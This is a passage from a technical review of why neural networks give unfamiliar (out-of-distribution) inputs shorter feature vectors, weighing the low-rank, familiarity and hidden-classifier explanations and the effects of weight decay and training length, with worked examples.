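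Measurements of larger networks give the premise some support. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, in several architectures, the largest singular values grow disproportionately during training and the effective rank of the weights falls, and that it falls further with stronger weight decay. But trained weights do not always have low rank. *VeFA* (2025) reports that the weight matrices of three pretrained transformers (CLIP ViT-B/16, RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 Medium) have full rank, and that up to about two thirds of their singular directions are needed to account for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values.

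For a layer with 768 inputs, two thirds is 512 directions. A feature vector pointing in a random direction would have about two thirds of its squared length, or 82% of its length, in that subspace. If the matrix treated those 512 directions equally, it would hardly shorten unfamiliar features. It treats them unequally, so the actual filtering is stronger, but the two-thirds figure is no reason to expect anything like the rank-one picture in a large transformer.

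### What the theorems establish

Kang and colleagues support their account with three formal results for simplified ReLU networks with $L$ layers of $m$ units and no biases. This design makes each network homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. The network gives one output $f(x)$ for a two-class problem with labels $y = \pm 1$, and every input has length at most 1. Training minimises the exponential loss $e^{-y f(x)}$ by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

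Proposition 4.1 is about familiar inputs. Suppose the network fits all $N$ training examples with margin $\gamma$, so $y_i f(x_i) \ge \gamma$ for each of them, and no layer stretches a vector by more than $C_0^{1/L}$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training data, the features $f_j$ at layer $j$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_j(x)\| \ge \frac{1}{C_0}\left(\gamma - \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{C_1 \log m}{N\gamma}\right)\right)$$

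on average over inputs like the training data. The idea is simple. The remaining layers can stretch the features by $C_0$ at most, so an output of size $\gamma$ needs features of length at least $\gamma/C_0$. The subtracted part allows for test inputs that the network gets wrong, and it goes to zero as $N$ grows.

The last term of the lower bound may go to zero very slowly, because the proposition requires $C_1 \ge C_0^{3L/2}$, which grows exponentially with depth. With $C_0 = 2$ and ten layers, $C_1$ is at least 32,768. For 512 units per layer and 50,000 training images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the last term is about 4, even without the constants hidden in the $\tilde{O}$. With a margin of 1, the lower bound is negative, so it does not constrain the features.

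Theorem 4.1 is about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a smaller network can fit the training data with margin 1, and gradient flow trains a deeper and wider one. Kang and colleagues show that the deeper network then has a single preferred direction in each layer, described by a rank-one projection $A_j$. If unfamiliar features have little length along that direction in some layer $j$, so that $\mathbb{E}\,\|A_j f_j(x)\| \le \epsilon$, then

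$$\mathbb{E}\,|f(x)| \lesssim C_0\left(\epsilon + C_2^{-1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right).$$

The theorem assumes that unfamiliar features miss the narrow subspace but does not explain why they would. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that these features miss it because training never optimises the network on such inputs, and they cite the measured alignment as evidence. The theorem also bounds the final output, although its title is about feature norms.

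The second term is a bigger problem because it can't be below 1 at any depth. In the proof, it is an upper limit on the root of a layer's stable rank, and no matrix has a stable rank below 1. So the bound is always at least $C_0(\epsilon + 1)$. But every input has length at most 1 and the layers together stretch it by at most $C_0$, so $|f(x)| \le C_0$ already holds for every input. As stated, the theorem doesn't limit unfamiliar outputs more than this trivial bound does.

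The proof contains a sharper expression that would support the result if the weight matrices approached rank one, because it would then go to zero with depth. But the proof adapts this step from a theorem by Timor and colleagues, which allows a stable rank of 2 in the limit. With a stable rank of 2, the part of the matrix outside its main direction can be as strong as the main direction, and the second term is about 1 again. The intuition may still be correct, but the evidence for it is the layer-wise measurement.

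Proposition 4.2 is about the constants. It adds one bias $\hat b$ to the output and considers the margin points, the training examples that the network separates least clearly. If gradient flow converges in direction, then

$$\hat b \propto \sum_{k} y_k,$$

summed over the margin points. With six positive and four negative margin points the sum is 2, so the bias is positive. If the mix of labels at the margin matches the mix in the whole training set, the bias leans the same way as the OCS.

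With a single output, though, the direction is only a sign, positive or negative. If 60% of the training labels are positive, the OCS for the exponential loss is $\frac12\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.20, but in the proof the bias grows without limit as training continues. Given the assumption about margin points, the proposition explains why the constants favour the more common class, but not why they also came close to the OCS in size in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

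### Making the constant a cautious answer

If unfamiliar inputs push the output towards a known constant, a designer can choose the loss so that this constant is a safe output. Kang and colleagues tried this on a task where the network may decline to answer. It scores 1 point for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 80%, since $p - 4(1-p) > 0$ requires $p > 0.8$.

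They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward of each option, and the network chooses the option with the highest prediction. The OCS here is the average reward of each option. Each of the ten balanced classes in CIFAR-10 is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, while abstaining always gives 0. A network that reverts to the OCS will therefore abstain, whereas a standard classifier reverts to spreading its probability over the classes and still picks one of them.

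Kang and colleagues compared the reward predictor with a standard classifier on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets. They also tested an oracle that calibrates a classifier's confidence on the unfamiliar data itself, then applies the best threshold. All three earned similar rewards on familiar data. As the shift grew, the reward predictor and the oracle abstained more often, while the standard classifier almost never did. The reward predictor's lead over the classifier became large compared with its gap to the oracle.

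The standard classifier was a weak baseline because its training didn't account for the four-point penalty for mistakes. The obvious remedy is to abstain whenever its top probability is below 80%, but the experiment tested this only in the oracle's calibrated form. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably not the best available. The experiment is better read as a demonstration that the choice of loss determines what a network outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

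### Missing familiar features

A second explanation, the familiarity hypothesis from 2022, holds that detectors such as MaxLogit work mainly because unfamiliar images lack features the network has learned to recognise, not because the detectors respond to anything new in the images. Unfamiliar images would then have short feature vectors because they activate fewer learned features. In a DenseNet trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes had on average about ten features with an activation above 1, compared with about six for images of the other four classes.

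The main experiment behind the hypothesis used photographs of everyday objects, with eight classes for training and seven held out. Its proponents blurred only the object in each picture to find which features respond to it. They then split the drop in each logit into contributions from different kinds of feature. In the image with the lowest MaxLogit, the drop was about 7.5, of which 6.2 came from features that normally switch on for the object and count in favour of the class. Across all 857 images of held-out classes, the same kind of feature accounted for nearly all the variation in MaxLogit.

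This nearly follows from the definition of MaxLogit. A logit is a weighted sum, and the features that can lower it by shrinking are those with large positive contributions. The experiment shows convincingly how MaxLogit works, but it does not show that the network contains no other sign of novelty.

If the hypothesis is right, hiding a familiar object should make the image look unfamiliar. Blurring the objects in familiar images lowered the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%. Training on more classes should help, because the network would learn more features that an unfamiliar input could lack. With ten CIFAR-100 classes as familiar and ten as new, adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC of MaxLogit from 75.7% to 88.6%. MaxLogit should also beat the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a feature vector is from the class means and so counts features irrelevant to the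 class. On CIFAR-10 with six known classes, the AUROC was 88.3% for MaxLogit and 59.7% for Mahalanobis. Only the blurring test does much to separate this hypothesis from others, since better features would help under many other theories too.

The two explanations fit together. Each row of a weight matrix acts as a feature detector, and its response is the dot product of that row with the incoming features. If a feature vector points away from the matrix's strong directions, few detectors respond, so "misaligned with the weights" and "missing familiar features" describe the same event. Kang and colleagues add a reason why the loss accumulates over layers, and the familiarity hypothesis adds what is missing from the picture. (A third account treats the norm as the confidence of a classifier hidden inside the network.)

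Both also imply that a new class will get a long vector if it shares most of its features with a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this outcome the "familiarity trap", in which networks confidently mistake new categories for training categories that closely resemble them.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that a detector can use more than the absence of familiar features. They hypothesize that small weights learned in training suppress some features, which helps to tell the known classes apart but discards information that would separate known from unknown. Their detector combines the features from before the final weights are applied with the products of features and weights. In their ablation tests, both parts were necessary for the improvement, and the method beat earlier ones across several architectures. If they are right,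 low-rank weights do discard the unfamiliar part of the signal, as Kang and colleagues propose, but a detector can recover some of it from the features before the weights are applied.

### Where the explanation applies

Some recent research builds on the low-rank mechanism without testing it again. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) applies it to text to find the words that justify a label, on the basis that inputs with information the network has learned should produce long representations, while the rest should be nearly orthogonal to the weights and produce short ones. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) studies networks that learn tasks one after another and forget the earlier ones. It also credits the low-rank filter with pulling unfamiliar features towards the origin, and adds a formal argument that familiar and unfamiliar features become orthogonal and an analysis of how weight decay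 and feature norm affect this.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) finds the opposite of reversion on a number of toy problems, where the outputs of standard networks "explode" outside the training range. It also shows theoretically that adding a single layer normalisation keeps the output bounded however far away the input is. This guarantee is weaker than reversion, because a bounded output needn't be close to the OCS.

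*Exactness at Inference* (2026) distinguishes two cases by architecture. Networks with softmax outputs and normalisation layers tend to revert to a constant output on unfamiliar inputs, because softmax probabilities can't diverge and normalisation limits the activations. Regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation extend the last linear piece of the function they learned, so their outputs grow without limit. The constant output may be more dangerous in practice, since people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than an absurd one.

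Architecture can't explain the whole difference, because Kang and colleagues also saw features shrink in networks without normalisation. The kind of unfamiliarity probably matters as much. Misalignment can make unfamiliar features short as long as the inputs are about as large as the familiar ones. Rotating a digit hardly changes the size of the input, and the theorems assume inputs of limited length. But in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every pixel by 10 makes every feature vector 10 times longer without changing its direction. In the rank-one layer above, an unfamiliar vector of length 100 with a cosine of 0.2 gives an output of length 30, more than twice the familiar 13.5.

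## Is the feature norm a form of classifier confidence?

*Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) explains the short features of unfamiliar inputs through classifier confidence instead of low-rank weights. Park and colleagues argue that every hidden layer contains an implicit classifier whose largest logit equals the L1 norm of the layer's features. If classifiers are less confident about unfamiliar inputs, those inputs should have smaller feature norms. An older idea was that cross-entropy training lengthens familiar features, but Park and colleagues point out that familiar features are still longer than unfamiliar ones when weight decay shortens all features during training.

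### A classifier inside a hidden layer

Take a network of fully connected ReLU layers without biases. Once you know which units ReLU leaves on for a given input, the rest of the network is a chain of matrix multiplications, and you can multiply the chain out into one matrix. If $a(x)$ is the feature vector at some hidden layer, the logits are

$$z(x) = C(x)\,a(x),$$

where $C(x)$ is the product of all the later weight matrices, leaving out the units that are off. It has one row per class.

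For example, let $a = (2, 1)$, and let the next layer have two units that compute 2 − 1 = 1 and −2 + 1 = −1. ReLU switches the second unit off, so the next features are (1, 0). With final weights (2, −1) for class A and (−1, 3) for class B, the logits are 2 and −1. Only the first unit contributes to the logits, so class A's row of $C$ is 2 × (1, −1) = (2, −2) and class B's is −1 × (1, −1) = (−1, 1). Multiplying these rows by (2, 1) gives the same logits. An input with features (1, 2) would switch on the other unit instead and get a different matrix. $C$ is the same for every input only at the last hidden layer, where it is the final weight matrix.

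Park and colleagues then replace each entry of $C$ with its sign, 1 if it is positive and −1 otherwise. The result, $B$, defines the hidden classifier, whose logits are

$$\bar z(x) = B(x)\,a(x).$$

In the example, the rows of $B$ are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the hidden logits are 1 and −1, and the label is still A.

Keeping only the signs of the weights can change the label, though. With features (1, 3) and class rows (5, −1) and (−1, 0.1), the real logits are 2 and −0.7, but the hidden logits are −2 and 2. Park and colleagues rule this out by assuming that training has turned each familiar feature vector towards the row of its correct class until the two agree in sign at every coordinate, and more than 90 degrees away from the sign rows of the other classes. The hidden classifier then labels every familiar input correctly.

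### The norm as an upper limit

Their Theorem 3 compares the norm with the hidden logit of any class $k$, for any input:

$$0 \le \|a\|_1 - \bar z_k \le \|a\|_\infty \, \|\text{sign}(a) - b_k\|_1.$$

Here $b_k$ is the row of signs for class $k$, $\|a\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of $a$, and the sign of zero counts as −1. If the features have the same signs as the correct class's row, the right-hand side is zero, so the norm equals that class's hidden logit, which is also the largest.

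For ReLU features, let $S_+$ be the total activation of the units with sign 1 for the class, and $S_-$ the total for the units with sign −1. The hidden logit is $S_+ - S_-$ and the L1 norm is $S_+ + S_-$, so the norm exceeds the logit by $2S_-$. The two are equal when no active unit has sign −1 for the class.

Here are three feature vectors for a class with signs (1, −1, 1, −1):

| Features | L1 norm | Hidden logit | Gap | Bound on the gap |
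|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 1, 1, 0) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The signs of (3, 0, 1, 0) match the class exactly. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the largest entry is 1 and two signs are wrong, each by 2, so the bound is 1 × 4 = 4, which equals the gap. For (3, 1, 1, 0), the bound is loose because it uses the largest activation, 3, for the one wrong unit, whose activation is only 1.

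A wrong sign on a unit with zero activation does not change the hidden logit. If the class had signs (1, 1, 1, −1), the hidden logit of (3, 0, 1, 0) would still be 4, although the bound would allow a gap of 6. Park and colleagues therefore note that matching signs are sufficient but not necessary for a small gap.

The vectors (3, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same L1 norm but very different hidden confidence, because the norm adds the evidence against a class to the evidence for it. The theorem therefore guarantees that a short feature vector has low hidden logits for every class, but not that a long one has a high hidden logit for any class.

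It also concerns the L1 norm, while most work on feature norms uses L2. Park and colleagues connect the two through the standard inequality that the L1 norm is between 1 and $\sqrt d$ times the L2 norm, where $d$ is the number of features. For 512 features, $\sqrt d$ is about 23, so the two norms can easily rank inputs differently. In the table, (3, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same L1 norm, but their L2 norms are 3.16 and 2.

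### Why would unfamiliar inputs have low hidden confidence?

Nothing so far explains why unfamiliar inputs get short vectors. Park and colleagues get there with Corollary 4, which assumes that the unfamiliar input has low hidden confidence:

$$\max_k \bar z_k(x_{\text{OOD}}) + \delta < \max_k \bar z_k(x_{\text{ID}})$$

for every familiar input $x_{\text{ID}}$, where $\delta$ is at least the error bound from Theorem 3 for the unfamiliar input and its top hidden class. It follows that the unfamiliar input has a smaller L1 norm than every familiar one.

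The term $\delta$ matters a great deal. Suppose there are two classes with signs (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), and familiar inputs have a hidden confidence of 4. Compare two unfamiliar inputs:

- Features (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) give a hidden confidence of 0 and an error bound of 2. Since 0 + 2 is less than 4, the corollary applies, and the norm is 2.
- Features (2, 2, 2, 2) also give a hidden confidence of 0, but the error bound is 8. The corollary doesn't apply, and the norm is 8, twice that of the familiar inputs.

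So the error bound must be small as well as the hidden confidence. This requires either that the signs of the unfamiliar features match some class or that the features are small. Training does not directly enforce the sign match on inputs it never used, and assuming small features comes close to assuming the conclusion.

Park and colleagues rely on existing learning theory for the claim that confidence is low on unfamiliar inputs, and say that this theory guarantees the norm's ability to detect them. The theory is much more conditional. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend one of the cited works and study whether some algorithm that sees only familiar data can get as close as you like to the best available detector as the data grow, whatever unfamiliar distribution it later meets. They prove that this is impossible in general, and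 that it can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. For fully connected networks without such overlap, it is possible if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the result gives little indication of how much data a detector would need.

Fang and colleagues present their positive results as support for scores such as MSP and energy, but those results concern whether a good detector can be learned. They don't establish that an ordinary classifier, trained to separate its own classes, will be unsure about everything else. Fang and colleagues also conclude that one shouldn't expect a detector that works universally. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, likewise study which learning algorithms can succeed. They call the existing theory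 "highly pessimistic" and show that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability.

The hidden-classifier theorem therefore links the small feature norms of unfamiliar inputs to the hidden classifier's low confidence on them, but it doesn't explain why that confidence is low.

### Measuring the hidden classifier

Park and colleagues checked the first half of their argument on a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. During training, the hidden classifiers became more accurate and more certain. The signs of the features agreed better with those of the correct class, and the gap between norm and hidden logit shrank along a similar path. They report similar trends with two other activation functions, with and without biases, and on the digit datasets SVHN and MNIST.

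These measurements support Theorem 3 for familiar images, but they can't support Corollary 4, because they measure agreement with the correct class and an unfamiliar image has no correct class. High accuracy for a hidden classifier in an early layer also doesn't mean that the layer has already separated the classes, because the classifier's matrix $C(x)$ contains all the later weights and depends on which later units the input switched on.

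A more direct test is to use the hidden confidence as a detection score. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC averaged 94.2% over five unfamiliar datasets. The L1 norm of the same layer averaged 92.4%, and MaxLogit, computed from the network's actual output, averaged 86.8%. If the norm were exactly the hidden classifier's top logit, the first two figures would be identical. The small difference would be expected if some unfamiliar images have long vectors made partly of conflicting evidence. The larger gap between the hidden confidence and MaxLogit means that the hidden classifier's confidence is not a substitute for the output's confidence.

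In both experiments, the network's output for each class is the cosine similarity between the final embedding and that class's weights, divided by 0.1. Park and colleagues argue that training with this output amounts to training with ordinary logits with the vectors' lengths limited, provided that the correct logit is positive and the others are negative. They take the norm from the hidden layer before the embedding, and training doesn't fix the length of that layer's vector.

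On ImageNet, the plain norm detected unfamiliar inputs poorly despite its equality with confidence. In a ResNet-50 with 78.7% accuracy, the L1 norm at the corresponding layer had an average AUROC of only 58.0%. Park and colleagues attribute this to the norm leaving out the units that familiar inputs switch off, and they propose a "negative-aware" norm that includes them. Müller and Hein (2025) object more broadly in *Mahalanobis++* that the finding of smaller norms for unfamiliar inputs rests mostly on simple networks and strong over-training, and doesn't hold in general.

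### One set of images, five sets of labels

The theorem does not depend on what the classes mean. The classes could be cats and trucks, or arbitrary groups of images, as long as the network learns to tell them apart. Park and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 images under five labelling schemes. They scored images by the L1 norm of the last hidden layer and used six unfamiliar datasets, including CIFAR-100, SVHN and textures.

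The schemes differ in whether there is anything to tell apart, and in whether images with the same label have anything in common:

| Labels | Does the norm separate unfamiliar images from training images? | Does this carry over to new CIFAR-10 images? | Activation entropy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten true classes | Yes | Yes | Rises |
| A separate class for each image | Yes | No | Rises |
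| A separate class for each image, with altered copies | Yes | Yes | Rises |
| Random binary labels | Yes | No | Rises |
| One label for all images | No | Nothing to carry over | Does not rise |

A network trained on random labels can only succeed by memorising each image's label. Its feature norm then separates the memorised images from out-of-distribution ones, but it does not separate new CIFAR-10 images from out-of-distribution ones. Giving every image its own class has the same effect, unless training also includes cropped and recoloured copies of each image. With those copies, the network has to treat different versions of the same image alike, and its feature norm separates new images from out-of-distribution ones too.

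This result shows that "familiar" can mean either that the network trained on an image or that the image is new but of the same kind. Training on any task that requires telling images apart makes the feature norm larger for the training images than for everything else. The norm is also larger for new images of the same kind only if images that share a label are related in content.

Park and colleagues group the single-label network with those whose results generalize to new images, because its scores on training and test images differ little. But its norm doesn't separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones, so that small difference is weak evidence of generalization. The conclusion that the results generalize therefore rests on four networks, all with the same architecture and training images.

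The last column of the table is the activation entropy, which measures how varied the on/off behaviour of the units is. For a unit that a share $p$ of the familiar images switches on, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

averaged over all units. It is 0 for a unit that is always on or always off, 0.33 for one that is on for a tenth of the images, and 0.69, the maximum, for one that is on for half of them.

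The signs provide the link to the hidden classifier. If training pushes a unit up for classes with sign 1 and down for classes with sign −1, the unit switches on for some classes and off for others. With only one label, all images can have the same pattern, and Park and colleagues found that the patterns collapsed in that network. Their further claim that learning to discriminate maximises the entropy is too strong, because a unit that responds to exactly one of ten equally common classes is very useful for telling the classes apart, but its entropy is less than half the maximum.

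In the four networks that had to tell images apart, the norm's AUROC was higher at epochs with higher activation entropy. This is only modest evidence for a causal link, because both quantities tend to rise during training, and any two quantities that do so will correlate across epochs. Entropy also can't indicate whether the norm will work on new images, because it also rose in the network with random labels, whose norm did not separate new CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones.

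### Hidden confidence and low-rank weights

The low-rank account may provide the reason that is missing from Corollary 4. If the features of an unfamiliar input mostly miss the strong directions of the weights, the next layer's units respond weakly, whether they count for or against a class. $S_+$ and $S_-$ are then both small, so the norm and the hidden confidence fall together. The labelling experiment is consistent with this account, since a network that memorises its training images must also shape its weights around their features.

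The confidence account and the low-rank account predict different norms for an input that combines features of several known classes. Suppose that a typical cat has features (3, 0, 1, 0), a typical truck has (0, 3, 0, 1), and an unfamiliar picture has features halfway between them, at (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5). With the two sign rows used above, its hidden logits are both 0, so if the norm measured confidence, the picture should have a short feature vector. But its features lie entirely within directions that the weights pass on for familiar images, so the low-rank account gives no reason to expect them to shrink. The picture's L1 norm is 4, the same as for the cat and the truck.

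The two also differ on depth. Kang and colleagues expect the signal from an unfamiliar input to fade from layer to layer, and they observed this in their measurements. Theorem 3 applies to each layer separately and gives no reason for the ratio between unfamiliar and familiar norms to keep falling. Park and colleagues did find that the norm worked better in deeper layers, where activation entropy had also grown more, but this observation does not follow from the theorem.

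Changing the training labels could provide a sharper test of the two accounts. Telling 50,000 individual images apart plausibly requires weights with more strong directions than telling ten classes apart, and such weights filter out less of an unfamiliar input. On the low-rank account, the norm gap should then be smaller when every image has its own class. On the hidden-classifier account, the number of strong directions shouldn't matter as long as the network learns the task. Park and colleagues measured activation entropy in these networks but not the rank of the weights, so their experiment doesn't decide between the two accounts.

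Evidence from regression favours the low-rank account, at least as the more general of the two. When Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict age from photographs of faces, the norm of its features in an internal layer shrank as they blurred the photographs more strongly. That network has no classes, so its feature norm cannot equal a top hidden logit.

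## How do training length, weight decay and accuracy change the norm gap?

The low-rank and hidden-classifier accounts both take a trained network as given, but the length of its feature vectors also depends on how it was trained, especially on the number of epochs and the strength of weight decay. Theory predicts much of this dependence for training images but almost none of it for unfamiliar ones. The evidence for unfamiliar images is experimental, and most researchers measured detection scores that depend on the norm rather than the norm itself.

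### Norm growth without weight decay

Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy loss by making all its logits larger. Without weight decay, no finite weights minimize the loss, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues.

The growth is slow. Take a single weight $w$ that starts at 0, with loss $e^{-w}$. Gradient descent with tiny steps gives

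$$\frac{dw}{dt} = e^{-w}, \qquad w(t) = \log(1+t),$$

so the weight is 4.6 after 100 units of time and 9.2 after 10,000. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the weight vector of a linear classifier grows at the same logarithmic rate when gradient descent trains it on classes that a linear boundary can separate.

A linear classifier has fixed inputs, so only its weights can grow. A deep network also trains its features. To see the effect, let the feature be a single number $h$ that training can change freely, with logit $wh$ and loss $e^{-wh}$. Then

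$$\frac{dw}{dt} = h\,e^{-wh}, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = w\,e^{-wh},$$

and $w^2 - h^2$ never changes. If both start at 1, they stay equal and grow together. They reach 2 after about 9 units of time, 3 after about 520 and 4 after about 298,000. A feature norm measured without weight decay thus depends on when someone stopped the training, although the dependence becomes very weak.

### How weight decay sets the training norm

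With weight decay, the norms of training images settle. The usual way to show this is the unconstrained-features model, which much of the theory of neural collapse uses. It treats the feature vector of each training image as a free variable, as if the earlier layers could produce any features at all. Let $W$ hold the class weights and $H$ the feature vectors of all $N$ training images. The model minimises

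$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(Wh_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. The penalty on $H$ stands in for weight decay on the earlier layers.

Now multiply $W$ by a number $a$ and divide $H$ by it. The logits stay the same, so the cross-entropy does too, and the penalty becomes

$$\frac12\left(a^2\lambda_W\|W\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_H\|H\|^2}{a^2}\right).$$

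At a minimum, no choice of $a$ can improve on $a = 1$. Setting the derivative at $a=1$ to zero gives the balance

$$\lambda_W\|W\|^2 = \lambda_H\|H\|^2.$$

Suppose there are $C$ classes with $n$ images each, and neural collapse is complete. Every feature vector then has the same length $\rho$, and every class weight vector the same length $\omega$. The balance becomes $\lambda_W C\omega^2 = \lambda_H nC\rho^2$, so

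$$\frac{\rho}{\omega} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_W}{n\lambda_H}}.$$

This is only the ratio. The product $\omega\rho$ follows from the loss. Under collapse the correct logit is $\omega\rho$ and each of the others is $-\omega\rho/(C-1)$. Minimising over $\omega\rho$ shows that the network leaves a probability of

$$q = (C-1)\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}$$

on the wrong classes together, which corresponds to

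$$\omega\rho = \frac{C-1}{C}\,\log\frac{(C-1)(1-q)}{q}.$$

If the formula gives a $q$ of $(C-1)/C$ or more, the penalties are so strong that the best solution sets every weight and feature to zero. For ten classes and weaker penalties, the results look like this:

| $\lambda_W$ | $n\lambda_H$ | Probability on wrong classes | Weight norm $\omega$ | Feature norm $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.45% | 2.61 | 2.61 |
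| 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.9% | 3.52 | 1.76 |
| 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.9% | 1.76 | 3.52 |
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 1.8% | 2.36 | 2.36 |

Penalising the features four times as strongly shortens them by a third, but penalising the class weights four times as strongly makes the features a third longer. Quadrupling both penalties shortens the features by only a tenth. More weight decay can therefore raise or lower the feature norm, depending on which layers it affects. Ordinary weight decay applies to all layers at once, as in the last row. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's output to a standard spread, so shrinking the weights just before it doesn't shrink the features.

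The balance constrains only the training images' features. The unconstrained-features model has no function from images to features, so it assigns no feature vector to an image outside the training set. Two networks could have identical features for every training image but very different features for the same unfamiliar image.

Halving every feature norm halves the norm gap but leaves the AUROC of a norm-based detector unchanged. Weight decay can therefore change detection only if it shrinks the norms of unfamiliar and familiar features by different proportions.

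### Norms of known and unknown classes during training

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tracked feature norms while training a small convolutional network on six CIFAR-10 classes, keeping the other four as unknown. Open-set recognition means classifying the known classes while flagging images from new ones. The network had 128 features, or two in a version for plotting, and no bias in its final layer. Known and unknown images had similar average norms at the start, but the norms of the known classes grew substantially more during training than those of the unknown ones, even with a weight decay of 0.0001.

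Their explanation comes from the cross-entropy loss of one image with correct class $c$,

$$-w_c\cdot h + \log\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h}.$$

Lengthening $h$ lowers this loss when the network already classifies the image correctly. For an image that it gets wrong, the second term rewards smaller logits for the wrong classes, and shortening $h$ is one way to get them. Take the earlier example of three unit-length class weights with cosines of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.2 to the feature vector:

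| Feature norm | Loss if class 1 is correct | Loss if class 2 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

If class 1 is correct, a longer feature vector in this direction is always better, but if class 2 is correct, the best length is zero. Vaze and colleagues expect a network to treat images of new classes like the training images it is uncertain about, and to give them short feature vectors too.

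The argument has two weak steps. First, a network can lower the loss on a misclassified image by turning its feature vector towards the right class instead of shortening it, and with 128 features and six classes it has plenty of room to do that. Vaze and colleagues found the same pattern with 128 features as with two, so the shortening does seem to happen, but the loss doesn't force it. Second, the argument extends from hard training images to unfamiliar ones, which the loss never includes. Late in training there may also be no hard training images left, because a large enough network eventually fits them all. From then on, lengthening any training image's vector lowers the loss.

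Park and colleagues rejected Vaze and colleagues' argument because the gap persists when weight decay shortens all features. If cross-entropy created the gap simply by lengthening familiar features, a network whose features all get shorter shouldn't have a gap.

This refutes the claim that familiar features must grow, but a weaker version of the argument survives. Whether norms rise or fall during training depends on where they start. If the loss and weight decay balance at a length of 2.6, features that start at length 1 grow and features that start at length 10 shrink. In both cases the loss counteracts the shrinking of familiar features by weight decay, and it does so for unfamiliar features only through what they share with familiar ones. The same effect can therefore make the features of known classes grow faster than those of unknown classes or shrink more slowly. This also fits the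 low-rank account, in which weight decay removes the directions that training images don't need.

### Detection can peak before training ends

Longer training can make detection worse, although we would expect it to help, or at least do no harm, if the loss keeps supporting familiar features. In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and measured the FPR95 of the energy score on three unfamiliar datasets during training. Detection was best around epoch 60 and then got worse, while accuracy on familiar test images was still improving. They also found that detection was best at an intermediate stage with several architectures and learning-rate schedules, and on CIFAR-100.

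Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, because the loss on familiar test images was still falling. Zhu and colleagues blame atypical training images, which the network still misclassified at epoch 60 and learned afterwards. As the network memorised them, it also became more confident about unfamiliar images, and their energy scores overlapped more with those of familiar images. Zhu and colleagues tuned the network on typical and atypical images separately and concluded that further training on the atypical ones may impair detection.

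Their remedy undoes a trained network's memorization of those images. They first switch off a random share of its weights, which makes it misclassify atypical images, and record the average training loss of this damaged network. Then they fine-tune the original network towards that loss. If the damaged network's loss is 0.6 and the original's is 0.01, fine-tuning raises the loss to 0.6 and holds it there. A variant leaves the weights unchanged and learns which ones to switch off for detection, so the full network can still classify.

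On CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet-101, the fine-tuned version lowered the average FPR95 of the energy score from 42.7% to 33.3% and raised the AUROC from 92.1% to 93.7%, while accuracy dropped from 94.0% to 92.8%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy dropped much more, from 74.9% to 64.6%, while FPR95 fell from 78.5% to 74.1% and AUROC didn't improve. The variant that switches off weights kept the full accuracy and had an FPR95 of 72.2%, but its AUROC was slightly lower than the original's.

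The gains were also uneven across unfamiliar datasets. For the CIFAR-10 network, FPR95 fell from 57.1% to 41.6% on textures and from 59.1% to 46.3% on photographs of plants and animals. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 stayed at about 54.6% and AUROC fell slightly. So the late decline that this method repairs seems to affect far-OOD images more than near-OOD ones.

It isn't clear how the feature norm changed in these runs, because energy also depends on other factors and Zhu and colleagues analysed only the scores. The loss table above suggests one plausible mechanism. Once the network has turned a hard image's vector towards the right class, lengthening that vector lowers the loss, and unfamiliar images that share the hard image's odd features would get longer vectors too. That would narrow the norm gap, but rising confidence on unfamiliar images could equally come from better alignment with some class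 weight.

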